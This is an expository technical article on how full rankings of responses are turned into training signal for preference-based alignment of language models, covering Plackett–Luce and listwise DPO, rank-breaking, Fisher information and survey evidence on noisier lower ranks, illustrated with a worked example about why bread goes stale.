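# Full rankings in preference-based alignment: the information they add and the noise they bring

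## How rankings become training signal

Preference-based alignment methods train language models on judgements about which responses are better. These judgements often compare several responses to one prompt. Suppose the prompt is "Why does bread go stale?" and a language model writes four responses. Response A explains, correctly and briefly, that the starch in the crumb recrystallises. Response B contains the same explanation, buried in three paragraphs of baking history. Response C says bread goes stale only because it dries out, which is at most half of the explanation. Response D gives a recipe for croutons instead of answering the question. An annotator ranks them A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D, where ≻ means "is preferred to".

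This is a full ranking, an ordering of all K responses (here K = 4) from best to worst. Most training methods instead use pairs, each with a preferred ("chosen") response and a rejected one, and adjust the model to make the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. A ranking of four responses contains six such pairs. Developers have to decide which pairs to train on, or whether to train on the whole ranking.

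### Where the rankings come from

Some rankings come directly from people. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 participants in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of at least five prompts and explained their choices. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) instead had annotators pick one preferred response out of four, which left the other three unordered. They collected 233,319 comparisons this way.

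In other projects, a second language model judges the responses. The developers of LLM-jp-4, a Japanese and English model, sampled four responses to each prompt and had a judge model score most of them for helpfulness in whole numbers from 1 to 10, according to the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026). Sorting the scores produces a ranking, but whole-number scores often tie, as B and C would if the bread answers scored 9, 7, 7 and 3. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the judge rates each response from 1 to 5 on four aspects. The developers average the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, which yields fractional scores that seldom tie.

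The third source is a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs the score. Developers fit it to human comparisons and can then score as many new responses as they like. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, built their rankings by scoring several responses per prompt with a reward model. Once the scores are removed, such a ranking has the same form as a human one, but its mistakes may have quite different causes.

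### From utilities to the probability of a ranking

The standard statistical account starts from a utility for each response, a number u for how good it is, plus a random error that differs from one judgement to the next. The annotator prefers whichever response has the highest sum of utility and error. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer right tail), the probabilities take a simple form. For two responses it is the Bradley–Terry model:

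P(A ≻ B) = exp u(A) / [exp u(A) + exp u(B)] = σ(u(A) − u(B))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. Suppose the four bread answers have utilities of 1.79, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, whose exponentials are about 6, 3, 2 and 1. Then A beats B with probability 6/9, A beats D with probability 6/7, and B beats C with probability 3/5. Adding a constant to all four utilities doesn't change these probabilities, because the formula uses only differences. The probabilities do depend on the size of those differences relative to the random error, which economists call the scale. If every utility were half as large and the error stayed the same, A would beat D with probability 0.71 instead of 0.86.

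The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings; economists know it as the rank-ordered or exploded logit. It builds a ranking from the top. As *Choice by Elimination via Deep Neural Networks* (2016) explains it, one chooses the first item, then the second from those that remain, and so on. Each of these choices is a stage, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the stages:

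Stage 1, A from all four: exp u(A) / [exp u(A) + exp u(B) + exp u(C) + exp u(D)] = 6/12

Stage 2, B from the remaining three: exp u(B) / [exp u(B) + exp u(C) + exp u(D)] = 3/6

Stage 3, C from the remaining two: exp u(C) / [exp u(C) + exp u(D)] = 2/3

P(A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/6

If the four responses were ordered at random, this ranking would come up one time in 24. D is the only response left for last place, so ranking K responses takes K − 1 stages. For a ranking y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yK, the factor at stage k is exp u(yk) divided by the sum of exp u over yk and every response ranked below it.

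The formula rests on the strong assumption that the same utilities, on the same scale, apply at every stage. This implies that the annotator is exactly as careful when choosing between C and D at the end as when picking A at the start.

### DPO and its listwise version

Developers usually train a reward model with the Bradley–Terry objective, using the model's score r as the utility. The loss for each pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty of strength β discourages it from drifting from a reference model, which is normally the language model as it was before reinforcement learning.

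Direct preference optimization, or DPO, removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from a known result: for any reward r, the language model that best solves the penalised problem is

π(y|x) = πref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where π(y|x) is the probability of response y to prompt x, πref is the same probability under the reference model, and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible text. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the model:

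r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / πref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The awkward last term depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, written r̂, and the DPO loss for a pair follows from it:

r̂(y) = β log [π(y|x) / πref(y|x)]

DPO loss = −log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected))

Training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* uses β = 0.5. At that value, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of D, relative to the reference model, has implicit rewards of about +0.35 for A and −0.35 for D, which give A a 2/3 chance of beating D. To reach the 6/7 in the bread example, the ratio of A's probability to D's would have to be 36 times that in the reference model.

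The same substitution works for a whole ranking. Inside each Plackett–Luce stage all the responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) drops out of every stage, as Rafailov and colleagues showed in an appendix. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, took this listwise form of DPO as their starting point. For the bread answers it is the sum of three terms:

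Listwise loss = −log {exp r̂(A) / [exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(B) + exp r̂(C) + exp r̂(D)]}
− log {exp r̂(B) / [exp r̂(B) + exp r̂(C) + exp r̂(D)]}
− log {exp r̂(C) / [exp r̂(C) + exp r̂(D)]}

Ordinary DPO is the case K = 2. If the list held only A and D, one stage would remain, with probability exp r̂(A) / [exp r̂(A) + exp r̂(D)]. Dividing top and bottom by exp r̂(A) gives 1 / [1 + exp(−(r̂(A) − r̂(D)))], which is σ(r̂(A) − r̂(D)). The negative logarithm of this probability is the DPO loss. Any difference between listwise and pairwise training therefore comes from the third and later responses.

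### Five ways to use one ranking

Pair construction is the rule that turns a ranked or scored list into training pairs. A listwise loss removes the need for this step by training directly on several stages of the ranking. Five options recur in the research.

The calculation in the last column of the table is based on the gradient of the DPO loss, which Rafailov and colleagues derived. Each training step raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, both with a weight of β × σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)). The weight is large when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order, and it shrinks as the chosen response's reward rises above the rejected one's. At the start of training, the model and its reference are identical, so all implicit rewards are zero and each pair has a weight of β/2. When one response is chosen from several, the corresponding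 push on the winner is one minus its current probability of winning, and the push on each loser is minus its own probability of winning.

| Construction | What it uses from A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D | First push on A, B, C, D (in units of β) |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | Six separate pairs: A≻B, A≻C, A≻D, B≻C, B≻D, C≻D | +1.50, +0.50, −0.50, −1.50 |
| Best versus worst | One pair: A≻D | +0.50, 0, 0, −0.50 |
| Best choice only | Stage 1, which implies A≻B, A≻C, A≻D | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
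| Top-k, with k = 2 | Stages 1 and 2, which imply the same three pairs plus B≻C, B≻D | +0.75, +0.42, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Full ranking | Stages 1 to 3, which imply all six pairs | +0.75, +0.42, −0.08, −1.08 |

How the pushes are distributed across responses matters more than their overall size, which a developer can offset with the learning rate. If training uses only the best choice, the first step pushes B, a correct but long-winded answer, down exactly as hard as the crouton recipe. Adding the second stage separates B from the worse responses, and adding the third separates C from D. Ranking depth, the number of top places that training uses, therefore determines how the model treats mediocre responses. With four responses, a top-3 ranking is a full ranking, because only one response is left for last place.

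The full ranking and the set of all pairs contain the same six pairwise orderings but give different losses. The all-pairs loss treats these orderings as separate judgements and multiplies their two-way probabilities. With the utilities above, that product is about 0.13, whereas the Plackett–Luce probability of the ranking is 1/6, or about 0.17.

Both ways of building pairs are widely used. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on all pairs, while many academic studies, as Tang and Feng note, score several responses and keep only the highest and the lowest. The LLM-jp-4 developers also kept only the highest and lowest by their judge's scores, then filtered the pairs. For helpfulness, they required a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 points, and they discarded pairs in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. Scores of 9, 7, 7 and 3 would pass the score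 filters, and the tie between B and C would not matter because neither enters the pair.

Mistakes at the bottom of the ranking also affect the constructions differently. If the annotator carelessly swaps C and D, best versus worst trains on A≻C, which is still true but less stark. The all-pairs set contains one false pair out of six. Training on the full ranking now pushes down hardest on C, the half-right explanation, instead of D, the crouton recipe.

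### Two meanings of noise

Researchers call a ranking noisy when it contains random error or consistent error, and they do not always distinguish the two. Averaging repeated judgements reduces random error, which varies from one judgement to the next, but not consistent error, which skews them in the same direction each time.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use what they remember about a user, includes a small test of random error. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. If every participant had a settled favourite in each pair and picked it with a fixed probability, that probability would be about 80%, and a majority vote over three independent judgements would find the favourite about 90% of the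 time. The sample is too small for these figures to be precise, and the pairs did not come from longer rankings, but the result suggests that even a single comparison between two responses can be unreliable. The researchers also found the "slightly better" verdicts so inconsistent that they tested their models only on the "much better" ones. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which preferences reverse more often when two responses are closer in utility.

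Repeating the judgement would not help with the judge in *Apertus 1.5*. The developers ran it deterministically over some 6.2 million responses, so a second pass should return the same scores, mistakes included. Mistakes that consistently favour an irrelevant feature do more harm than arbitrary verdicts on near-ties, which go in all directions and largely cancel across thousands of prompts. Length is often suspected of being such a feature, and the LLM-jp-4 developers' limit on length ratios guards against this. OpenAI reported a related problem when it had a reasoning model rank the same four responses as its participants, according to the company's written rules for model behaviour. It warned that the interpretation of those rules would be biased in ways that depend on which model does the ranking.

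Annotators can also disagree because their values differ. In a survey of 15,000 people in five countries, Zhang and colleagues found large differences in the values that respondents favoured in chatbot answers. Two annotators who rank B and C in opposite orders may both be reporting a stable preference, but in pooled data their disagreement looks like random error.

The lower places of a ranking can be informative even when they contain random error. Under the Plackett–Luce model with the utilities above, C and D change places in one comparison out of three, and with enough data the frequency of these reversals shows how far apart the two are. But if the lower stages contain more random error than the upper ones, as economists have reported for rankings in surveys, a model with a single scale will misjudge the utility differences. Consistent error in the lower places would be worse, because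 more data would only reinforce the wrong order. Tang and Feng suspect that picking the best few responses is relatively easy and that ordering the rest is harder. Wu and colleagues make a similar point about reward models, which have to draw finer distinctions as the list grows. Still, an annotator who stops after naming A provides no information about whether a half-right explanation is better than a recipe for croutons.

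## Statistical theory: how much a full ranking adds

When many annotators judge the four bread answers, their top choices alone give some evidence about C and D, because a few people will pick each of them. Under the Plackett–Luce model with the utilities above, C should be picked first twice as often as D. The lower places of a ranking therefore add to the evidence from the top place, and if the model is correct, we can calculate how much they add.

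### What each stage contributes

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, the average curvature of the log-likelihood at the true utilities. If the log-likelihood has a sharp peak, a small change in the utilities makes the data much less probable, so the data determine the utilities precisely. The variance of a good estimate is roughly one divided by the total information. With several utilities, the information is a matrix, and its trace, the sum of the diagonal entries, adds up the information about each utility.

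Take a stage at which m responses remain and response i wins with probability pᵢ. The log-likelihood is the winner's utility minus the logarithm of the sum of exp u over all m responses. Differentiating it twice with respect to uᵢ gives −pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), whichever response wins. The trace is therefore the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which equals 1 minus the sum of the pᵢ². If all m responses have the same utility, every pᵢ is 1/m and the trace is 1 − 1/m. For four equally good responses this gives:

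Stage 1, four responses remain: 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Stage 2, three remain: 1 − 1/3 = 2/3

Stage 3, two remain: 1 − 1/2 = 1/2

Full ranking: 3/4 + 2/3 + 1/2 = 23/12 ≈ 1.92

A single comparison of two responses is a stage with m = 2, so its trace is 1/2. A full ranking of four responses implies six pairwise comparisons but is worth only about 3.8 independent pairs (23/12 ÷ 1/2). The best choice is worth 1.5 pairs, the second stage adds 1.3, and the third adds exactly one because it compares two responses. Hajek, Oh and Xu (2014) derived a general result for equal utilities in *Minimax-optimal Inference from Partial Rankings*. In the notation used here, the trace for K responses is K − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which is again 23/12 for K = 4.

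| Responses ranked | Pairs implied | Worth of the best choice, in independent pairs | Worth of the full ranking, in independent pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 7 | 21 | 1.7 | 8.8 |
| 9 | 36 | 1.8 | 12.3 |

A best choice never carries as much information as two independent pairwise comparisons, however long the list. The information in a full ranking grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list, while the number of pairs it implies grows with the square of the length. Negahban, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Comparisons and Choices*, found similar scaling in a model where each user has different tastes, showing that complete orderings of k items cut the required number of samples by a factor of about k. If the responses were equally good, Zhang and colleagues' 233,319 best-of-four choices would carry as much information as about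 350,000 independent pairs, and full rankings of the same lists would carry as much as about 890,000.

Part of this advantage comes from showing the annotator more responses. Four responses could also make two separate pairs, so the fairer comparison is 3.8 against 2. Hajek and colleagues ran a simulation that held the number of items constant. They cut simulated rankings of 1,024 items into shorter lists and estimated the utilities from those lists. Going from one long list to pairs raised the mean squared error about fourfold when all utilities were equal, and about sixfold when they were spread out enough for the best item to beat the worst 98% of the time.

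### Which differences the lower places reveal

Real responses differ in quality, which changes the traces but barely changes each stage's share of the total. With the bread utilities, the three stages have average traces of about 0.65, 0.57 and 0.41, so the stages after the best choice still provide about 60% of the total, as they do when all four responses are equally good.

Full rankings add more information about weak responses than about strong ones, which the trace does not show. If annotators give only best choices, the variance of the estimated difference between A and B is 6 divided by the number of judgements. For C and D it is 18 divided by that number, because annotators rarely choose either. With full rankings, the numerators fall to about 3.4 and 3.8. Matching this precision with best choices alone would take 1.8 times as many judgements for A and B, but 4.7 times as many for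 C and D.

A simulation in *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) shows the same imbalance in much longer lists. Each of 16,000 simulated users ranked 128 items and revealed which items were in 16 of the positions. When these were the top 16 positions, the estimates for unpopular items had much larger errors than those for popular ones. When the positions were scattered over the whole list, the errors were about the same for all items. The top places therefore provide much of the information a developer needs if the only goal is to find the best response, but measuring how much worse an irrelevant response is than a partly correct one requires the bottom places.

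### Why six pairs are worth less than six

The results of the six pairwise comparisons in a ranking of four responses depend on one another. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, so the third result adds no information. Six separate comparisons could come out in 64 ways, but only 24 of these correspond to a ranking.

Comparisons that share a response are correlated even when neither determines the other's result. In the random-utility account, the annotator's error about A affects all three of A's comparisons, so an annotator who overrates A is more likely to rank it above each of B, C and D. If all four responses have equal utility, A ranks above C in half of all rankings, but in two thirds of those where A ranks above B. Only comparisons with no response in common, such as A against B and C against D, are independent.

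This dependence caused a practical problem for OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper that introduced InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had labellers rank between four and nine responses to each prompt to collect comparisons faster. They first shuffled the resulting pairs into one dataset, but a single pass over it made the reward model overfit, fitting peculiarities of the training data and predicting new comparisons less well. Each of the K responses to a prompt could appear in up to K − 1 separate updates, so one pass had much the same effect as several, and this model overfitted whenever it saw data repeatedly.

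Ouyang and colleagues solved the problem by putting all pairs from one prompt into a single batch element, so that the model learned from them in the same update. Validation accuracy and loss improved considerably. The change also saved computation, because the model processed each response once instead of once for every pair it appeared in. Each batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons, excluding ties.

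The fix changed the timing of training on the pairs, but the loss still treated them as separate judgements. The loss also divided by the number of pairs, so a ranking of nine responses counted as much as a ranking of four, although the ranking of nine contains about three times as much information when utilities are equal. Hajek and colleagues' all-pairs estimator instead weights each pair from a ranking of K items by 1/(K − 1), so a ranking of nine counts 2.25 times as much as a ranking of four.

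### When pairs recover the true utilities

Statisticians call this practice of extracting pairs from rankings and treating them as independent comparisons rank-breaking. An estimator is consistent if it converges on the true values as the data grow. For full Plackett–Luce rankings, using all pairs with equal weight is consistent, even though pairs from the same ranking are dependent. Under this model, A beats D with probability 6/7 whatever else is on the list. Over many rankings, the observed proportions for each pair therefore approach the true probabilities, and the dependence only makes those proportions noisier. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, proved that this estimator is consistent even as the number of items grows. They also showed that the estimated utilities are those for which each item's expected rank matches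 its average observed rank.

Consistency can fail when the rule for extracting pairs depends on where the responses rank. Suppose annotators rank the four bread answers and an analyst keeps only the top and bottom response from each ranking. A comes first and D last in 29.2% of rankings, and the reverse happens in 1.1%. Among the extracted pairs that contain both, A beats D about 27 times as often as D beats A, whereas the true odds are 6 to 1. The rule keeps this pair only when A and D are at opposite ends of the ranking, and the better response wins more often in those rankings than in the rest. More data would not remove the bias. The table shows the odds under other rules.

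| Pairs extracted from rankings of A, B, C and D | Odds that A beats D among those pairs (true odds 6:1) |
|---|---|
| First against last | 27:1 |
| First against second | 1.8:1 |
| First against each of the other three | 6:1 |
| All six pairs | 6:1 |
| All five pairs implied when the annotator names only the best and the worst | 7:1 |

Azari Soufiani and colleagues found the general rule, which Khetan and Oh restate: a breaking that compares the response in one position with any response below it must compare that response with all of them, and with equal weight. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) contains a matching theorem for maximum-likelihood estimates from the extracted pairs. The rule is needed because dropping some of a stage's losers according to their final position disturbs the ratio between opposing pairs. When the analyst compares the stage's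 winner with every loser, A gets its pair against D whenever A wins the stage, and D gets the reverse pair whenever D wins it, so the two pairs occur in the ratio 6 to 1.

The last row of the table shows equal weighting failing for a partial ranking. An annotator who names A as best and D as worst implies five pairs, since only B and C remain unordered. With equal weights, the estimated odds of A over D settle near 7 to 1 instead of the correct 6 to 1. The pairs B≻D and C≻D cause the error, because they come from the middle of the ranking and the comparison between B and C that belongs with them is missing. Giving those two pairs zero weight and A's three pairs equal weight restores the correct odds but discards the annotator's judgement about the worst response.

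The full likelihood can keep that judgement. It adds up the probabilities of all the rankings compatible with the answer, here A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ D and A ≻ C ≻ B ≻ D, which give 1/6 + 1/8. This is easy with two rankings, but the number of compatible rankings can grow factorially with the size of the unordered groups. For such data, *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs in Learning to Rank* (Khetan and Oh, 2016) proposes a compromise that breaks rankings into comparisons between sets of items. Larger sets give more accurate estimates but require more computation.

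An inconsistent method can be the better choice. In one simulation in *Data-driven Rank Breaking*, Khetan and Oh compared a consistent estimator with an inconsistent one that used randomly chosen pairs, giving both the same number of comparisons. With small samples, the inconsistent estimator could be more accurate because its estimates varied less, but the consistent estimator's error kept falling as the data grew.

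The argument for using all pairs extends beyond Gumbel errors, as long as the analyst uses the two-way formula that fits the errors. In any random-utility model with independent, identically distributed errors, the chance that A beats D depends only on the utilities of those two responses. The argument for comparing only the top response with the rest doesn't extend, because it relies on a special property of Gumbel errors. *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* proves that for symmetric error distributions, such as the normal, only breaking the ranking into all pairs with equal weight is consistent. Khetan and Oh remark in *Computational and Statistical Tradeoffs* that general random-utility models have no consistent rank-breaking, but for symmetric errors the later theorem is the better guide. In practice, reward models and DPO use the logistic formula whatever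 the errors are, and the effect of a mismatch is a separate question.

### The whole ranking or all its pairs

With language models, annotators almost never rank the same response many times, so developers can't estimate a separate utility for each response. A reward model has to generalise from features that responses share. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) analysed a simplified version in which the reward is a weighted sum of d fixed features, as if one trained only the last layer of a language model. It compared two ways of estimating the weights from n Plackett–Luce rankings. K-wise maximum likelihood maximises the probability of the whole rankings, while the other method splits each ranking into all its pairs, as InstructGPT did.

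Fitting whole rankings and fitting pairs are both consistent, with errors that shrink in proportion to √(d/n). Zhu and colleagues proved a weaker guarantee for whole rankings, by a factor of K², or 16 for four responses, but they attribute this to a loose proof rather than to the method. Their large-sample result favours whole rankings, because maximum likelihood with the correct model has the lowest possible variance and the pairwise version generally has a higher one.

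The difference in variance is small for short lists. Han and Xu's variance formulas imply that the all-pairs estimator retains about 94% of the information in a ranking of four equally good responses, equivalent to 3.6 independent pairs instead of 3.8. For nine responses, it retains about 88%. In their simulations, the all-pairs estimates were also only slightly more variable. Treating the pairs as independent distorts the stated uncertainty more than the estimates. For four equally good responses, the true standard errors are about 29% larger than those calculated as if the six pairs were independent.

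Weighting the pairs unequally recovers part of the lost information. With four responses, the first stage contributes three pairs, the second two and the third one, so equal weighting gives the top response the most influence. Khetan and Oh recommend weighting each pair by 1/(K − p), where K is the number of responses and p is the position of the preferred response in the pair. For four responses the weights are 1/3, 1/2 and 1, which give each stage the same total weight. In the example with equal utilities, this raises the share of information retained from 94% to about 97%. In simulations with much longer lists, where users ranked only their top choices, the weighted pairs performed as well as the full likelihood and better than equally weighted pairs.

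A more precise reward model doesn't guarantee a better language model. Zhu and colleagues constructed a problem with four possible responses in which always picking the one with the highest estimated reward earns, on average, at least 0.1 less reward than the best choice, no matter how many comparisons are collected. A method that lowers the estimated reward of responses the data cover poorly avoids this failure. Ranking the same responses more completely would not have the same effect as adding responses that are missing from the data.

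### The same utilities and the same scale at every stage

All of these results depend on the Plackett–Luce model's assumption that utilities are constant and share a single scale. Zhu and colleagues mention that one could add a temperature to set the scale, but it would be a single number for the whole ranking, and they fix it at 1. They also assume short lists, because people find it hard to compare many items. They cite advice to offer no more than seven options, but some of InstructGPT's labellers ranked nine.

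The value of the lower places depends on this assumption. Suppose that random error is twice as large when the annotator orders the last two of four equally good responses. Information falls with the square of the error's scale, so the third stage contributes 1/8 instead of 1/2, and the full ranking is worth 3.1 independent pairs instead of 3.8. That is still more than the 2.8 pairs' worth in the first two stages, but only if the analyst knows about the extra error and models it. If the model used a single scale, the additional reversals between C and D would look like evidence that the two are close in quality, and collecting more rankings would not correct the mistake.

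## Survey evidence: do people rank their top options more reliably?

Economists began testing in the early 1980s whether the lower places of a ranking contain extra random error. Their surveys ask people to rank products, holidays or policies, and they worry that respondents choose a favourite carefully but rank the rest with less care. They have mostly inferred this from how their estimates change as they use more of the ranking, and have seldom checked it by asking the same person twice.

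### Adding one rank at a time

Economists usually write an option's utility as a weighted sum of its attributes, such as a holiday's price and length. They call the weights coefficients and estimate them from people's choices. Analysts can infer utilities from choices only relative to the size of the random error, so they assume a fixed size, and any actual change in the error changes the estimated coefficients instead. Doubling the random error therefore has the same effect on the estimates as halving every coefficient.

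The test first estimates the coefficients from first choices alone, which are stage 1 of the Plackett–Luce model. The analyst then adds the second stage, estimates them again, and continues down the ranking. If the model is correct, every depth gives consistent estimates of the same coefficients, and leaving out the lower ranks only reduces precision, as Yan and Yoo (2014) explain in *The seeming unreliability of rank-ordered data as a consequence of model misspecification*. As ranks are added, the standard errors should shrink and the estimates should change only by chance.

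Chapman and Staelin (1982) turned this comparison into a pooling test. An analyst fits one model with the same coefficients at every stage and another with separate coefficients for different stages. If the second model fits better by more than chance would explain, the stages should not be pooled. Chapman and Staelin noted that each extra rank reduces the sampling variance but may bring in less reliable answers. They advised using only the first few ranks and applying the test to decide where to stop.

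Hausman and Ruud (1987), in *Specifying and testing econometric models for rank-ordered data*, analysed rankings of eight mobile phones. The coefficients moved closer to zero as more ranks were added, a pattern known as attenuation. Yan and Yoo note that estimates also shrink with each added rank in many later studies. Hausman and Ruud recommended relying on the top few places but found no general rule for how many, because the number depended on the product and the length of the list.

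Ben-Akiva, Morikawa and Shiroishi (1991), in *Analysis of the reliability of preference ranking data*, estimated a scale for each rank and attributed the smaller scales at later stages to the difficulty of the choice. Yan and Yoo report that in some studies, including this one, the constants for particular alternatives sometimes grew with ranking depth while the other coefficients shrank. The extra random error implied by a smaller scale should pull estimates towards zero, so it can't explain why those constants grew.

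### A separate scale for each stage

Hausman and Ruud proposed a model that allows for noisier lower ranks. It is called heteroscedastic, which means that the size of the random error varies. It multiplies all utilities at stage k by a scale μₖ:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ yK) = the product, over stages k = 1 to K − 1, of
exp[μₖ u(yₖ)] / {exp[μₖ u(yₖ)] + exp[μₖ u(yₖ₊₁)] + … + exp[μₖ u(yK)]}

The first scale is fixed at 1. If the others are also 1, this is the Plackett–Luce model. A scale of 0 means the respondent picks at random from the remaining options.

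Suppose the scales in a ranking of the four bread answers are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. A still comes first with probability 1/2. Once A is out of the way, B comes second with probability 0.42 instead of 0.50, and C beats D with probability 0.54 instead of 0.67. The information in each stage falls with the square of its scale, so for four equally good responses the total is:

3/4 + (1/2)² × 2/3 + (1/4)² × 1/2 ≈ 0.95

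With equal scales it was about 1.92. The full ranking is now worth 1.9 independent pairs instead of 3.8, and the two lower stages provide about a fifth of the information instead of three fifths.

An analyst who assumed a single scale for these data would underestimate the size of the coefficients. When the options are close in utility, the estimates are close to a weighted average of the stage scales, with each stage weighted by the information it would provide if the scales were equal. First choices alone would give the right coefficients. Adding the second stage would reduce them to about 76% of their true size, and adding the third to about 63%.

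The scales in a large Dutch survey fell about as far, though over many more stages. In *A multinomial and rank-ordered logit model with inter- and intra-individual heteroscedasticity*, Castelein, Fok and Paap (2020) analysed how 2,261 people ranked 16 political goals, such as fighting crime and protecting freedom of speech. They estimated that the random error, which is the inverse of the scale, was 1.36 times its initial size at the fifth choice, twice its initial size at the tenth and 4.54 times at the fifteenth and last. The scale therefore fell from 1 to 0.74, 0.50 and 0.22. The survey showed the goals in random order, so their position on the page can't explain the fall.

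These figures imply a large loss of information, but the lower places still add some. If the 16 goals were equally popular, a full ranking with these scales would contain about 42% of the information it would have with equal scales. That is still 5.7 times as much as a first choice alone would contain. The first five choices would provide about 65% of the total and the last five about 8%.

Ignoring the change in scale also distorted the estimates. The coefficient for "maintain order", measured against "take good care of immigrants", was 2.45 with one scale for all stages and 4.04 with a separate scale for each stage. The goals stayed in roughly the same order, so the error mainly affected the size of the differences between them.

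### Respondents who can rank different numbers of options

An average scale of 0.22 at the last place could mean that everyone chose with great difficulty, or that some people chose as accurately as before and the rest guessed. Fok, Paap and van Dijk (2012), in *A rank-ordered logit model with unobserved heterogeneity in ranking capabilities*, separated these possibilities by letting respondents differ in how many places they can rank. Their model divides people into groups, and members of group j order their top j options by preference and the rest at random. The analyst doesn't know who belongs to which group, so the model estimates each group's size along with the coefficients.

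Fok and colleagues warn that using complete rankings can cause substantial bias if some respondents can't rank all the options. Their model avoids this bias and gives more precise estimates than first choices alone, as long as some people can rank more than one option. A fixed cut-off after the first few ranks discards good answers from capable respondents and may keep guesses from others.

Castelein and colleagues applied a version of this model to the political goals, allowing people's preferences to differ. Their estimates imply that about 92% of respondents still chose as accurately at ninth place as at first, and that about half did so at last place, so most of the guessing began after ninth place.

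But it is hard to tell a person who guesses from one with unusual tastes. If most respondents rank fighting crime near the top, someone who sincerely puts it last looks careless in a model that assumes shared preferences. Fok and colleagues estimated that 4% of people couldn't accurately pick even their first goal. When Castelein and colleagues let preferences vary between people, that group disappeared. Vijfwinkel (2017), in *Modelling heterogeneity in rank-ordered data*, compared both kinds of model and found that they led to contradictory conclusions about whether people differed in ability or in taste.

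### Is the bottom or the middle less reliable?

Rankings of political goals suggest that reliability falls all the way down the list, but a survey of American physicians shows much less decline. *Logit Models for Sets of Ranked Items* (Allison and Christakis, 1994) analyses 413 physicians' rankings of eight life-sustaining treatments, from the one they were most likely to withdraw to the one they were least likely to. It estimates separate coefficients for the top four places and for the rest. The two sets of coefficients differed by far more than chance would explain (χ² = 74.3 with 7 degrees of freedom), so a test of whether they can be pooled would reject using the full ranking.

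But the difference didn't look like carelessness. If the physicians had ordered the lower places more randomly, all the later coefficients should have been closer together. Their standard deviation was only 5% lower, at 0.767 against 0.810 for the earlier ones. Allison and Christakis concluded that the lower ranks could stay in the analysis, since treating them as ties would waste a good deal of information. It may have helped that the questionnaire allowed physicians to give several treatments the same rank, as about half of them did, so they didn't have to invent an order where they had no preference.

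Other researchers have suggested that the middle of the list is the hard part, because people easily recognise what they like most and least. Best–worst elicitation is based on this idea. Respondents name the best and worst options, and in the repeated version they then do the same with the remaining options until the ranking is complete. Scarpa and colleagues (2011) found larger scales in the early stages of this procedure, even though one of those stages asks for the worst option, and took this as a sign that the procedure is easier than ranking from the top.

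Castelein and colleagues found some evidence that people rank both their top and bottom options reliably. In their best-fitting model, people could move from accurate choices to a less accurate phase, then to guessing, and then back to accurate choices for the bottom ranks. The estimated transition probabilities imply that only about one respondent in ten had returned to full accuracy by the last choice. About one in five was guessing, and most of the others were in the less accurate phase, with a scale of 0.44. Some people apparently knew what they liked least, but across the whole sample the bottom ranks were still noisier than the middle ones.

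Giergiczny, Dekker and colleagues (2017), in *Testing the stability of utility parameters*, compared ranking from the top with best–worst elicitation by having 822 students in Warsaw rank sets of four holidays. In some sessions the students named the best holiday, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. In others they named the best, then the worst, then the better of the middle two. Both procedures produce a full ranking, so Giergiczny and colleagues could also analyse each set of rankings as if it had come from the other procedure.

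| How the students answered | How the researchers coded the rankings | Scale at stages 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best, best, best | Best, best, best | 1, 0.83, 0.87 |
| Best, best, best | Best, worst, best | 1, 1.00, 0.57 |
| Best, worst, best | Best, best, best | 1, 0.84, 0.83 |
| Best, worst, best | Best, worst, best | 1, 1.02, 0.56 |

The scales depend almost entirely on how the rankings are coded. When the researchers coded them from the top down, the choice between the last two holidays had a scale of 0.83 to 0.87, no worse than the choice of the second-best. When they coded the same rankings as best–worst choices, naming the worst option looked as reliable as naming the best, and the choice between the middle two looked much noisier. Both codings used the same answers, so the difference can't come from how carefully the students ranked the holidays.

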